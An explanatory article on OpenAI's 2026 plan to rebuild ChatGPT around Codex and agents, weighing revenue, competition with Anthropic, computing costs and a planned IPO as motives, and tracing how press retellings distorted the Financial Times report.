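# OpenAI's June 2026 ChatGPT Overhaul: The Revenue and Stock-Listing Motives

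## How OpenAI earns money and how a US company goes public

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company whose main product is the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would rebuild ChatGPT to give more prominence to products that earn more, especially its coding tool Codex, ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public. To judge how far money and the share sale explain the redesign, readers need to know what OpenAI charges for, what a US company has to publish before it lists its shares, and what terms like "annualised revenue" measure.

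### The company and its products

In ChatGPT's basic form, a user types a question and a language model writes an answer. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that it began as a research preview, which people went on to use for homework and household budgets, and then at work.

Codex is an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. A programmer who asks Codex to fix a bug can leave it to read the relevant files, change them, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also had an agent for general office tasks, ChatGPT Work, built on Codex technology. A job with many steps generally takes far more computing than a single reply, so agents cost more to run, and OpenAI can charge more for them.

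A "superapp" is one application that combines several products. For OpenAI, that means chat, coding, agents, web browsing and partner companies' services inside ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) used the word more narrowly, for a ChatGPT centred on personal agents that act on the user's behalf.

### What OpenAI charges for

ChatGPT first made money from subscriptions. Individuals can use it for free or pay $8 a month for the Go plan or $20 for Plus. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users* gave these prices in April 2026, and the price tracker Costbench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* still showed them in October. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans above these, at $100, $200 and $500, so one subscriber on the $500 plan brings in as much as 25 on Plus. The more expensive plans mostly offer higher usage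 limits, plus faster or stronger models.

Companies buy ChatGPT seats, each of which covers one user and can be reassigned when somebody leaves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* lists a Standard seat at $25 a month, or $20 a month on annual billing, and a Premium seat, which includes more use of Codex and ChatGPT Work, at $125 a month, or $100 on annual billing. Large organisations negotiate Enterprise contracts.

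A subscriber on a flat fee who uses ChatGPT twice as heavily costs OpenAI roughly twice as much to serve but pays the same. OpenAI therefore caps usage and sells credits to people who hit the cap. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes them as a "pay-as-you-go add-on" that covers Codex and ChatGPT Work, among other features. Business customers can buy credits too. According to OpenAI's price list for Codex, the number of credits a task uses depends on the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* also included a Codex plan for development teams that had no seat fee and charged only for use.

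OpenAI's other business that charges by usage is its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. A ChatGPT subscription does not cover it. Friar wrote that customers' spending on the API grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". That description is generous, because customers who are charged by the token also pay for failed attempts.

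Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from users who pay little or nothing. OpenAI planned ads for the free version and Go, and said that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise would stay ad-free. The ads had arrived by June 2026, and SiliconANGLE reported a projection, without naming the forecaster, that they would become OpenAI's largest source of revenue by the end of the decade. If so, a redesign that favoured paid coding tools over casual chat would put some of that revenue at risk, because most of the advertising audience presumably uses casual chat. Friar also mentions commerce, where ChatGPT helps a user choose a product and the partner selling it benefits, but gives no figure for it.

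Codex does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. OpenAI includes it in every ChatGPT plan, even the free one, with limits that vary by plan. Codex Cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's own servers, is not available on Free or Go. Credits that customers spend on Codex are easy to count, but subscription fees are harder to assign. If a programmer pays $20 for Plus, uses Codex all day and chats twice a week, people could reasonably disagree about how much of the $20 is Codex revenue. Any figure for "Codex revenue" therefore depends on a choice about how to divide subscription fees.

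### The steps of a US listing

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. US law generally forbids such a sale until the company has registered it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Companies usually register with Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which investors read before deciding whether to buy.

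For example, OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went from filing a draft registration to pricing its shares between June and November 2026.

A company can start the process privately by sending the SEC a draft S-1. Until 2017 this option was open only to "emerging growth companies", which today broadly means those with revenue under $1.235 billion. That year the SEC extended it to large companies. SEC staff check the draft against the disclosure rules and accounting standards and send back comments, and the company revises and resubmits it. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* stresses that the staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

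Under the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), the draft does not count as a filing. Journalists write that a company has "filed confidentially", but "submitted" would be more exact. Nobody at the company has to sign the draft, the auditors need not give their consent, and no fee is due. The company may also leave out financial information that it reasonably expects not to need by the time it files publicly.

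At this stage the public may not even know that a draft exists. A company can choose to publish a short notice, as Anthropic did on June 1, 2026. The notice gave no figures for revenue, profit or loss, and Anthropic had not yet set the number of shares or their price. Anthropic said the draft gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review.

No rule requires a company that has submitted a draft to list by any date, or ever. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* explains that a company can get the regulator's comments out of the way first, then choose when to list based on other factors, such as the state of the market. If the company gives up before committing to a roadshow, the draft stays confidential, which the legal news service JD Supra notes spares it from looking like "damaged goods". OpenAI announced its own draft a week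 after Anthropic, writing in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had "not decided on timing yet". Press reports that a company with a draft at the SEC will list in a particular month therefore describe intentions, which can change.

Outsiders first see a company's accounts in the public filing. The company must publish its S-1, together with the original draft and every amended draft, at least 15 days before the roadshow begins. This version needs signatures and signed audit reports. A company of OpenAI's size has to include three years of audited financial statements, the risks management sees, significant lawsuits, the intended use of the money and management's explanation of the results. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, almost five months after its notice, putting its finances "on full display for the first time" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows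 $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. The filing still left the number of shares and the price range blank (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

Those numbers come with the roadshow, a round of presentations in which managers and their banks try to interest large investors. Anthropic (2026) opened its roadshow on November 10, 15 days after the public filing, offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

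During the roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, and use the answers to recommend a price. The company decides the final price and can complete the sale once the SEC declares the registration effective. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on November 18 at $83, above its price range, and increased the number of shares offered to 980 million. The sale totaled about $81 billion, of which roughly $2 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling and the rest, before fees, to the company. Trading was due to start the next day.

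A listed company must publish accounts every quarter and every year. The SEC also releases its correspondence with the company about the drafts, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

The pricing step also gives a company a reason to raise its revenue before a listing. Banks and investors value the company partly on its revenue, customers and financial results, so better results can support a higher share price, which brings in more money for the same number of shares. This incentive is real, but it is weak evidence of motive in any particular case, because companies with no plans to list also want more revenue.

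### Four measures that can disagree

Until a company files publicly, outsiders rely on what it chooses to announce and what leaks. The numbers they get tend to be of four kinds.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or a recent quarter's multiplied by four. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is largely computing. Operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, before interest and tax. Those costs include research and salaries, and may include pay in shares. Cash burn is how much more cash a company uses than its business brings in.

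Tern, an invented company, sells an AI assistant. In its second year, its monthly revenue rises in equal steps from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December.

| Tern's accounts | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in December | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Annualised revenue (December × 12) | $12 billion | $24 billion |
| Revenue earned in the year | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| Direct costs | $6 billion | $9 billion |
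| Gross margin | 40% | 50% |
| Other operating costs | $8 billion | $19 billion |
| Part of those costs paid in shares | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Operating loss | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Cash burn | $3 billion | $2 billion |

Tern's run rate has doubled to $24 billion, although its revenue for the year was only $18 billion. The gap comes entirely from growth, and the $24 billion will overestimate next year's revenue if customers leave in January. Gross margin has improved, so more of each dollar of sales is left to cover other costs. The operating loss has still more than doubled, because Tern spent heavily on research and staff. Cash burn has fallen because Tern paid $8 billion of those costs in its own shares. Existing shareholders bear that cost, as each of them now owns a smaller part of the company.

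A press release could open with the first or second fact and a critical article could open with the third, and both would be accurate.

The measures also change with decisions that have little to do with how well the business is doing. If Tern bought $6 billion of computer equipment at the end of December, its cash burn for the year would jump to $8 billion but its operating loss would barely change, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years of its use. Annual billing lowers cash burn instead. A customer who pays $240 in advance for a year's seat hands over all the cash at once, but the seller counts only $20 as revenue each month. Gross margin depends on which costs the accountants count as "direct". If $2 billion of Tern's computing costs came from users of its free version, reclassifying that amount as marketing would raise the gross margin from 50% to 61% without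 changing the loss.

Friar's figures for OpenAI, such as "$20B+" for 2025, are labeled ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue. ARR is similar to the run rate but should count only income likely to repeat. These figures are not the amounts OpenAI earned in each calendar year.

Headlines often use a fifth number, the net loss, which comes after interest, tax and various accounting adjustments and can be very misleading. Anthropic's filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that $72.4 billion of that loss consisted of non-cash fair-value charges, which record changes in the estimated value of financial items on the company's books without any money leaving the company. Without these charges, the loss was $8.3 billion. All five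 measures can also make a company's finances look better than they are, because none includes spending the company has promised for later years. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, identified $441 billion of such commitments in the same filing, more than 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half pace.

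## The June 2026 report that ChatGPT would be rebuilt around paid products

On June 7, 2026, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI plots biggest ChatGPT overhaul since launch* that OpenAI was about to rebuild its main product. The company's accounts were still private at the time. Ars Technica ran the same text a day later as *Chat is dead* (2026). Outlets in several languages then retold the story, often making a stronger claim about money than Criddle had.

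### The planned changes

Criddle wrote that OpenAI intended to turn ChatGPT into a superapp combining coding tools and agents, and that Codex would get more prominence and resources. The first changes would reach ChatGPT's website and mobile apps within weeks. OpenAI was adding prompts and features to direct users towards coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as the design service Canva and the travel site Booking.com. For example, someone who asked for birthday party ideas might see a suggestion to design the invitation in Canva.

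OpenAI planned to remove these prompts over time because it expected its models to recognise what a user wanted without them. In *Chat is dead*, a commentary on Criddle's article, the technology writer M.G. Siegler warned the partners to prepare for a return to "the background" once the prompts had gone.

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's executives increasingly saw ChatGPT as "a gateway to introduce users to higher-value products". ChatGPT had attracted nearly a billion users since its launch, but most consumers paid nothing. Most Codex users did pay, according to people familiar with the matter. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, which leaves roughly 850 million people without a consumer subscription. If 1% of them took the $20-a-month Plus plan, OpenAI would collect about $2 billion more a year, before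 the cost of serving them.

It is unclear whether Codex would work as a gateway to paid plans. Codex comes with every ChatGPT plan, so "pay for the service" probably means that most Codex users have a paid plan, which many may have had before they opened Codex. Developers were still the largest group of users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and they have an obvious reason to pay for help with their work. A casual user whom ChatGPT steers towards Codex may just use it for free. OpenAI did have some evidence that the tool could spread beyond programmers, since office and other knowledge workers made up about 20% of its users and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

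The other two destinations have a weaker link to paid products. Criddle did not report what OpenAI would earn when a user opened Canva or Booking.com, or how image generation would make money. OpenAI had also sidelined a checkout feature in ChatGPT that could have earned money from consumers without subscriptions. Criddle took that decision as a sign of the push for business customers. The phrase "around paid products" therefore fairly describes the plans for Codex but fits the rest of the redesign less closely.

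### What OpenAI had already made public

The plan was known before the June report. In March, OpenAI confirmed that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its browser in one desktop superapp, saying it had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp* (2026). In May, the company's president, Greg Brockman, took permanent charge of product strategy and told staff that ChatGPT and Codex would merge, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

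On June 2, five days before Criddle's article, OpenAI announced during a livestream for businesses that it would put Codex into the ChatGPT app everywhere "in the next few weeks". 9to5Mac took this to mean more Codex features inside ChatGPT, not a merger of the two apps. A day later, the technology news site The Information published an article on OpenAI's decision to combine them, and its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo discussed the coming merger on the site's daily show.

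Several of the numbers were public too. OpenAI had announced on June 2 that Codex had more than 5 million weekly active users, over six times as many as when its desktop app launched in February. Criddle put businesses' share of revenue at roughly 40% and wrote that OpenAI expected it to reach 50% by the end of the year, which matched what OpenAI had published in April.

Criddle's article added a description of how the interface would steer people and an account of how OpenAI's own staff explained the change. Siegler found "not a lot in here that we didn't already know", which is fair about the plan itself. The staff's explanations make the article useful for judging motive, provided readers keep track of who is speaking.

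### Who made which claim

| Claim in the Financial Times article | Who made it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT will become a personal agent for home and work | Thibault Sottiaux, head of core product and platform |
| In the long run people may talk to a single AI for everything | Alex Embiricos, head of enterprise product |
| OpenAI is shifting resources to win business customers and compete with Anthropic | More than a dozen current and former employees |
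| "Chat is dead" | One unnamed senior employee |
| The added products will bring in more revenue, and ChatGPT is a gateway to them | Unnamed executives, in Criddle's paraphrase |
| OpenAI is under pressure to raise revenue as it prepares for an IPO | Criddle, without a source |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are converging because both want an IPO | Jenny Xiao, an outside investor |

Sottiaux, who ran Codex before his promotion, described "your own personal agent" that could help "across everything in your life". Embiricos said users would not need many separate brands in a future with artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most tasks. Neither mentioned revenue or the listing in the remarks Criddle quoted.

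That silence is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because Sottiaux and Embiricos would probably have said much the same whether or not they had the IPO in mind. Executives seldom tell a newspaper that they are redesigning a product to impress investors, and US securities law limits what a company may say to encourage interest in its shares before an offering.

Sottiaux spoke in similar terms two weeks later at a technology conference in Paris. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*, wrote that the superapp was "partly meant to persuade investors" that OpenAI was more than a chatbot company. But she gave no source for that sentence, and nothing she quoted from Sottiaux supports it. Sottiaux gave a technical reason for the timing, saying that OpenAI's earlier web agent, Operator, had failed to catch on because the models were not ready, whereas newer models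 could use many more tools, understand ambiguous instructions and work safely with more permissions. If he is right, OpenAI had reason to build a general agent in 2026 with or without a listing. But he is not a neutral witness, since he helped build Codex and now runs the product based on it.

The employees' accounts are better evidence. More than a dozen sources is solid support for a newspaper story, and Criddle cites that many for the claim that OpenAI was reorganising to win "lucrative business customers" and compete harder with Anthropic. More sources support this commercial motive than any other in the article, and it does not depend on the IPO.

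One of those people said "Chat is dead", a remark about technology. Criddle quoted it to illustrate a belief inside OpenAI that the future lies with agents that carry out tasks, and the speaker did not mention money. The remark is also an exaggeration. Siegler observed that nothing else in the article suggested chat was going away, and thought it would be "wild" for OpenAI to give up the chatbot market. The remark is evidence of the mood of at least one senior person, but it is very little evidence of why the company acted.

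The best evidence that revenue was a motive is Criddle's account of what executives thought. They believed that the added products would "generate more revenue", and they saw ChatGPT as a way to lead people to those products. Executives could have expected more revenue without making the changes for that reason, but using ChatGPT to lead people to other products gives it a commercial purpose. The account is weaker because readers cannot tell whether executives told Criddle this themselves or employees described what their bosses believed. Even so, it fits with the prompts, the extra resources for Codex and the shift towards business customers, and there is little reason to doubt that OpenAI wanted the redesign to raise revenue.

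The stock listing is less clearly a motive for the overhaul. Criddle wrote that OpenAI was looking for new sources of growth "ahead of a planned listing this year", which establishes the order of events but not the cause. OpenAI announced its confidential draft S-1 on Monday, June 8, and TechSpot paired the filing with the overhaul in *OpenAI is going public and overhauling ChatGPT at the same time* (2026). But OpenAI had confirmed the superapp almost three months earlier. Criddle also expected the new strategy to be central to OpenAI's pitch to investors. That may well be true, but OpenAI could still have adopted the strategy for other reasons.

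The article's subheading describes ChatGPT as a route to "higher-margin products before a potential IPO", but the text mentions only more revenue and "higher-value" products, and gives no margins. Agents cost more to run than chat, so Codex could easily bring in more revenue per user at a lower margin.

### Jenny Xiao's argument about the IPO

Only one person in the article, Jenny Xiao, argued outright that the IPO caused the change. Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, told Criddle that about a year earlier OpenAI's strategy had been to "swing for the fences" while Anthropic's had been to "make money first". She said the two were now converging because both were aiming for an IPO and "investors care more about money than dreams".

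The general point is sound because a company about to sell shares has a reason to raise its revenue first. As an investor, Xiao is also well placed to judge what investors reward.

Her argument doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision, though. By her own account, Anthropic was already putting money first a year earlier, so OpenAI changed more than Anthropic did. OpenAI was also losing business customers to Anthropic, which gave it another reason to change. Nolan cited an index from Ramp, which tracks corporate spending across thousands of companies. In May 2026, 34.4% of US businesses in the index were using Anthropic and 32.3% were using OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had been ahead. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was largely responsible. OpenAI would have wanted to respond even if it had no thought of going public, and promoting its own coding agent would have been an obvious way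 to do so.

Siegler combined the two explanations. He argued that a year earlier, OpenAI's revenue and user growth had seemed strong enough for it to go public. Since then, Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue growth, Google had announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini chatbot, and ChatGPT's growth appeared to be slowing. "Anthropic is attacking the business while Google is attacking the usage," he wrote. In his view, competition forced the change, and the IPO made it more urgent because investors would soon compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. His explanation seems more plausible than Xiao's, although he was also an outsider with no more access to OpenAI's reasoning than she had.

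He also thought the redesign was risky, because ChatGPT had become a household name as a consumer product and making it more like a business tool might leave people unsure what it was for. If the redesign was meant to attract public investors, confusing the audience of OpenAI's best-known product could work against that aim.

### How the story changed in the retelling

The claim about revenue became stronger as the story spread. Reuters' *OpenAI Planning For Biggest ChatGPT Overhaul* (2026) said the superapp was intended "to boost revenue ahead of a planned share listing". Criddle had reported a belief about revenue and, in a separate sentence, the timing of the listing. Reuters combined the two into a single purpose. The summary was reasonable, and Reuters kept the description of the sources and warned that it could not immediately verify the story, but it stated outright a connection that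 the original had left open.

Other outlets went further. The News International's *OpenAI eyes major ChatGPT 'superapp' overhaul ahead of listing* (2026) described the aim as to "maximize revenue" before the IPO, and replaced the current and former employees with "multiple former employees". The second slip matters because people who have left a company may know less about its present plans and may be less friendly to it. The Jerusalem Post wrote that executives were aiming for the functions that offered "the most revenue possible", which nobody in Criddle's article said.

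SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s planned ‘superapp’ gets closer as one employee says ‘chat is dead’* (2026) described an effort to become "more profitable" before the IPO, which implies that OpenAI was already making a profit. Criddle had written of pressure to "forge a path to profitability", implying that it was not.

Bloomberg's version gave less weight to money. Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, wrote that a conviction about the future of agents was driving the strategy, whereas Criddle had said only that the changes "reflect" such a conviction. Goria mentioned competition with Anthropic but left out the executives' revenue expectations and the idea of ChatGPT as a gateway. Someone who read only Bloomberg would have attributed the redesign mainly to a belief about technology, rather than to the pursuit of money before a listing that Reuters'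 version suggested.

Goria also wrote that the redesign would add coding tools, image generation and partner apps. In the original report, OpenAI was adding prompts that directed people towards them. Those prompts, which Bloomberg's wording leaves out, are the most concrete sign that OpenAI meant to use ChatGPT as a gateway.

Life.ru's *OpenAI превратит ChatGPT в «суперприложение»* (2026), or "OpenAI will turn ChatGPT into a 'superapp'", contained the most serious misattribution. It opened by reporting that the company planned to change ChatGPT radically before its stock-market debut, and attributed this announcement to Sottiaux in an interview with the Financial Times. Sottiaux had given the paper an interview, and Life.ru accurately translated his remark about a personal agent, but the words Criddle quoted from him do not mention a listing. Readers of Life.ru would have thought that a senior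 OpenAI executive had publicly tied the redesign to the IPO, which would be far better evidence of motive than anything in the original article. Life.ru also dated the IPO to the second half of 2026, while Criddle had written only "this year".

The opening summary of Gao Zhimou's Chinese-language article *聊天已死* ("Chat is dead"), on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, presented the opinion of Xiao, an outside investor, as a description of OpenAI's strategy. It called the redesign a turn from "making dreams" for consumers to "making money" from businesses, without attributing the contrast to her. The article quoted her correctly near the end.

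The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* also attributed one anonymous employee's remark to OpenAI in their headlines. The Decoder corrected this in its first sentence, but many people read only headlines. OpenAI's official position was closer to the opposite, since it was putting Codex inside ChatGPT and keeping the chatbot as the entry point.

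Some retellings also changed the numbers. Life.ru turned Criddle's "nearly 1bn users since its launch" into a billion active users a month. ChatGPT may have reached that level, since Siegler knew of at least one report that it had, but OpenAI had not announced it and Criddle did not say it. Goria wrote that Codex's users had increased sixfold "since its launch", which suggests that Codex started with more than 800,000 weekly users. Criddle and OpenAI had both counted from the desktop app's launch in February.

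The 40% figure is the easiest to misread, because it covers revenue from all of OpenAI's business customers, whichever products they buy. Munene, in *OpenAI Plans Major ChatGPT Upgrade With Coding Tools and AI-Powered Agents*, attributed it to two million businesses "using Codex and related services". In the original, the two million businesses use "OpenAI's products", and many of them may pay for ChatGPT seats or the API and never use Codex. Munene did not write that Codex earned 40% of OpenAI's revenue, but a reader could easily conclude that and greatly overestimate what OpenAI stood to gain by promoting Codex. He also wrote that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the superapp, although it had done so nearly three months earlier.

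## The spring 2026 decision to merge products and drop others

On March 19, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from the same day that it planned a desktop superapp combining ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. Reuters reported that Greg Brockman would temporarily oversee the overhaul, while Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, would lead the sales team as the company prepared to market the app.

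Simo gave two reasons for the decision. She told employees in a memo that fragmentation had been slowing OpenAI down and "making it harder to hit the quality bar we want". Then, in a post on X confirming the Journal's story, she wrote that when new bets start to work, as Codex had, it is "very important to double down on them and avoid distractions", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026).

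Her complaint about fragmentation had some basis. In 2025 OpenAI launched or announced the Sora video generator, Atlas, shopping features and a hardware device. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees told the Journal that managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice. The Sora team was part of the research department even though it ran one of OpenAI's most prominent products. ChatGPT's agent mode, which could use a web browser, reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for.

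Simo had already told staff at a company meeting the week before that OpenAI could not let itself be "distracted by side quests". She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI would turn its customers into heavy users of computing by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool". CNBC obtained a partial transcript, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* summarised CNBC's March 17 report.

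The March plan was narrower than the redesign the Financial Times described in June. OpenAI would first extend the Codex app to office tasks, then merge ChatGPT and Atlas into it. The plan had no launch date, and the mobile ChatGPT app would stay as it was, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser*. The March announcement therefore does little to explain why OpenAI later added prompts to steer ordinary ChatGPT users elsewhere.

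The commercial idea behind those prompts dates back at least to March 31, when OpenAI (2026) wrote in its funding announcement that its consumer audience "becomes the front door for enterprise usage", because people who know ChatGPT from daily life would bring it to work. Executives had a similar "gateway" in mind in June.

### Sora and the data centres

On March 24, five days after confirming the superapp, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app had launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app was due to close on April 26. Sora's researchers would continue to work on simulations of the physical world for robotics.

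The closure went further than the Journal had reported on March 16, when OpenAI still planned to move video generation into ChatGPT. OpenAI dropped that plan eight days later. It also lost a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

OpenAI had begun retreating from some of its data-centre plans before the superapp report. On March 7, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped plans to expand their site in Abilene, Texas, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. On April 9, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre programme, and blamed energy costs and regulation. Six days later, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity in Narvik, Norway, that the site's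 developer had first intended for OpenAI.

Nolan described the British and Norwegian decisions as a retreat from "expensive infrastructure commitments". That is a little strong for Norway, where OpenAI had held talks but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In Texas, OpenAI gave up an expansion but kept the existing site. In all three places it was mostly declining to add capacity, which is easier than getting out of a signed contract.

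### New managers and departures

Simo went on medical leave on April 3 and Brockman took over the product organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms, and the chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, stepped down to recover from cancer.

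Three more executives announced their departures on April 17: Bill Peebles, who had run Sora; Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who led OpenAI for Science; and Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was folding the science group into its model, product and infrastructure teams and, citing Bloomberg, that Weil's research tool, Prism, would go to the Codex team.

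By June, Brockman's appointment was permanent and OpenAI had grouped its core products for consumers, businesses and developers under Sottiaux. Nick Turley, the former head of ChatGPT, had moved to a role with enterprise customers. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left that month, about five months after returning to OpenAI. On July 9, Simo said she would give up her full-time job for a part-time advisory one because her recovery would take longer than she had expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Lightcap announced his departure in August.

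These departures are weak evidence of why OpenAI changed course. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* tied the April exits to the end of the "side quests", which is plausible for Peebles and Weil, whose projects OpenAI was closing or breaking up. But Narayanan and Zoph worked on sales and products for businesses, which OpenAI wanted to expand, and Simo and Rouch stepped back because they were ill. Sottiaux's promotion is better evidence, since it put the man who had built up Codex in charge of ChatGPT.

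In June he said the aim was a single agent that could answer a quick question, plan and book a trip, or build an app to help a child learn trigonometry. He told Nolan that people would use one simple interface to "communicate, steer, and supervise your personal AGI". Codex would power the agent because, he said, Codex was "not specific to code anymore". He did not see a firm line between personal and office use, since both depended on giving the agent the right information and tools.

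Sottiaux had said similar things in the spring, when he told Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, that AI's effect on programming would spread to all office work within six months. His colleague Embiricos wanted to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's users without making them choose between "modes". OpenAI announced its draft S-1 between that interview and Sottiaux's conversation with Nolan, but his account of the product hardly changed. This is modest evidence that OpenAI did not invent the product argument to support the listing.

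### Four explanations

The sources offer four main reasons for the spring decisions. Each predicts somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A simpler product | OpenAI merges overlapping apps and the teams behind them, but has no reason to give up popular features or data centres |
| Scarce computing | OpenAI drops products that use a lot of computing for little return, and looks for more capacity |
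| Competition with Anthropic | OpenAI moves people and money to coding and business customers, and copies what works for Anthropic |
| Preparing for investors | OpenAI cuts losses, legal risks and spending plans, even where this does nothing for the product |

The desire for simplicity explains the merger itself and Sottiaux's new job well. Brockman added a technical version of the argument in an April interview, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI had built several slightly different versions of the "harness", the software that gives a model its context and tools, and wanted only one. A single harness would avoid duplicated engineering even if users never noticed the change.

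But OpenAI had motives beyond simplicity. Its March 31 announcement called the superapp "not just product simplification" but "a distribution and deployment strategy" that would let the company capture more of the value that agents create. A wish for fewer apps also explains the original plan to put video inside ChatGPT better than it explains the decision to abandon video.

A shortage of computing explains the end of video much better. OpenAI's statement on Sora mentioned growing "compute demand". Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos. At that rate, Sora would have cost about $5.5 billion a year, when the whole company was taking in $2 billion a month. The estimate came from outside OpenAI, and the real cost had probably fallen by March as the app became less popular, but even a fraction of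 the estimated amount would have been a lot to spend on it.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and not enough computing power even for those. Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to develop them separately. OpenAI kept image generation, which was popular and ran on the GPT architecture. That supports his account, because if OpenAI had just wanted to get rid of consumer creative tools or the copyright disputes they bring, it would have had clear reason to drop image generation too.

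The data-centre decisions look odd beside this, because a company short of computing would normally want more of it. The timing partly explains them. Data centres take a long time to build, so the expansion that OpenAI turned down in March could not have relieved a shortage that month. OpenAI also still wanted more capacity. On the day of the Sora announcement, Altman handed oversight of safety and security to colleagues so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres, The Information reported, as cited by Axios. A computing shortage does not explain why OpenAI walked away from particular sites, but the financing dispute in Texas and the energy prices in Britain suggest that cost was the reason.

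Simo's promise to create heavier users is also hard to reconcile with a computing shortage unless those users pay enough to justify the chips they use. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, made the same point about a dropped product, writing that Sora had used a massive amount of computing "without the financial return to justify it". A company that has to ration computing among products is bound to consider what each one earns, so a decision based on scarcity is also partly based on revenue.

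Competition with Anthropic is the motive for the merger with the most direct evidence. The Journal named Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger, and Simo told staff that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red". Anthropic already offered its Claude chatbot, its coding agent and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in one desktop app. It had also stayed out of image, audio and video generation. Merging its desktop apps and closing Sora made OpenAI's product line more like Anthropic's.

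Brockman was more guarded. He conceded that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding models usable in real, messy projects, but said it had started to fix this in mid-2025 and had since caught up. He also denied that OpenAI was shifting from consumers to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with what Simo had told employees a few weeks earlier. Her account deserves more weight because she was speaking to staff who had to act on it, whereas he was on a podcast.

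Rivalry does not fully explain these decisions. Giving up a site in Norway does not help OpenAI win programmers back from Claude Code. And if OpenAI had cared only about large companies, one app for everybody would have been a strange choice because, as Nolan pointed out, such buyers tend to distrust all-purpose platforms and prefer tools that fit their existing systems.

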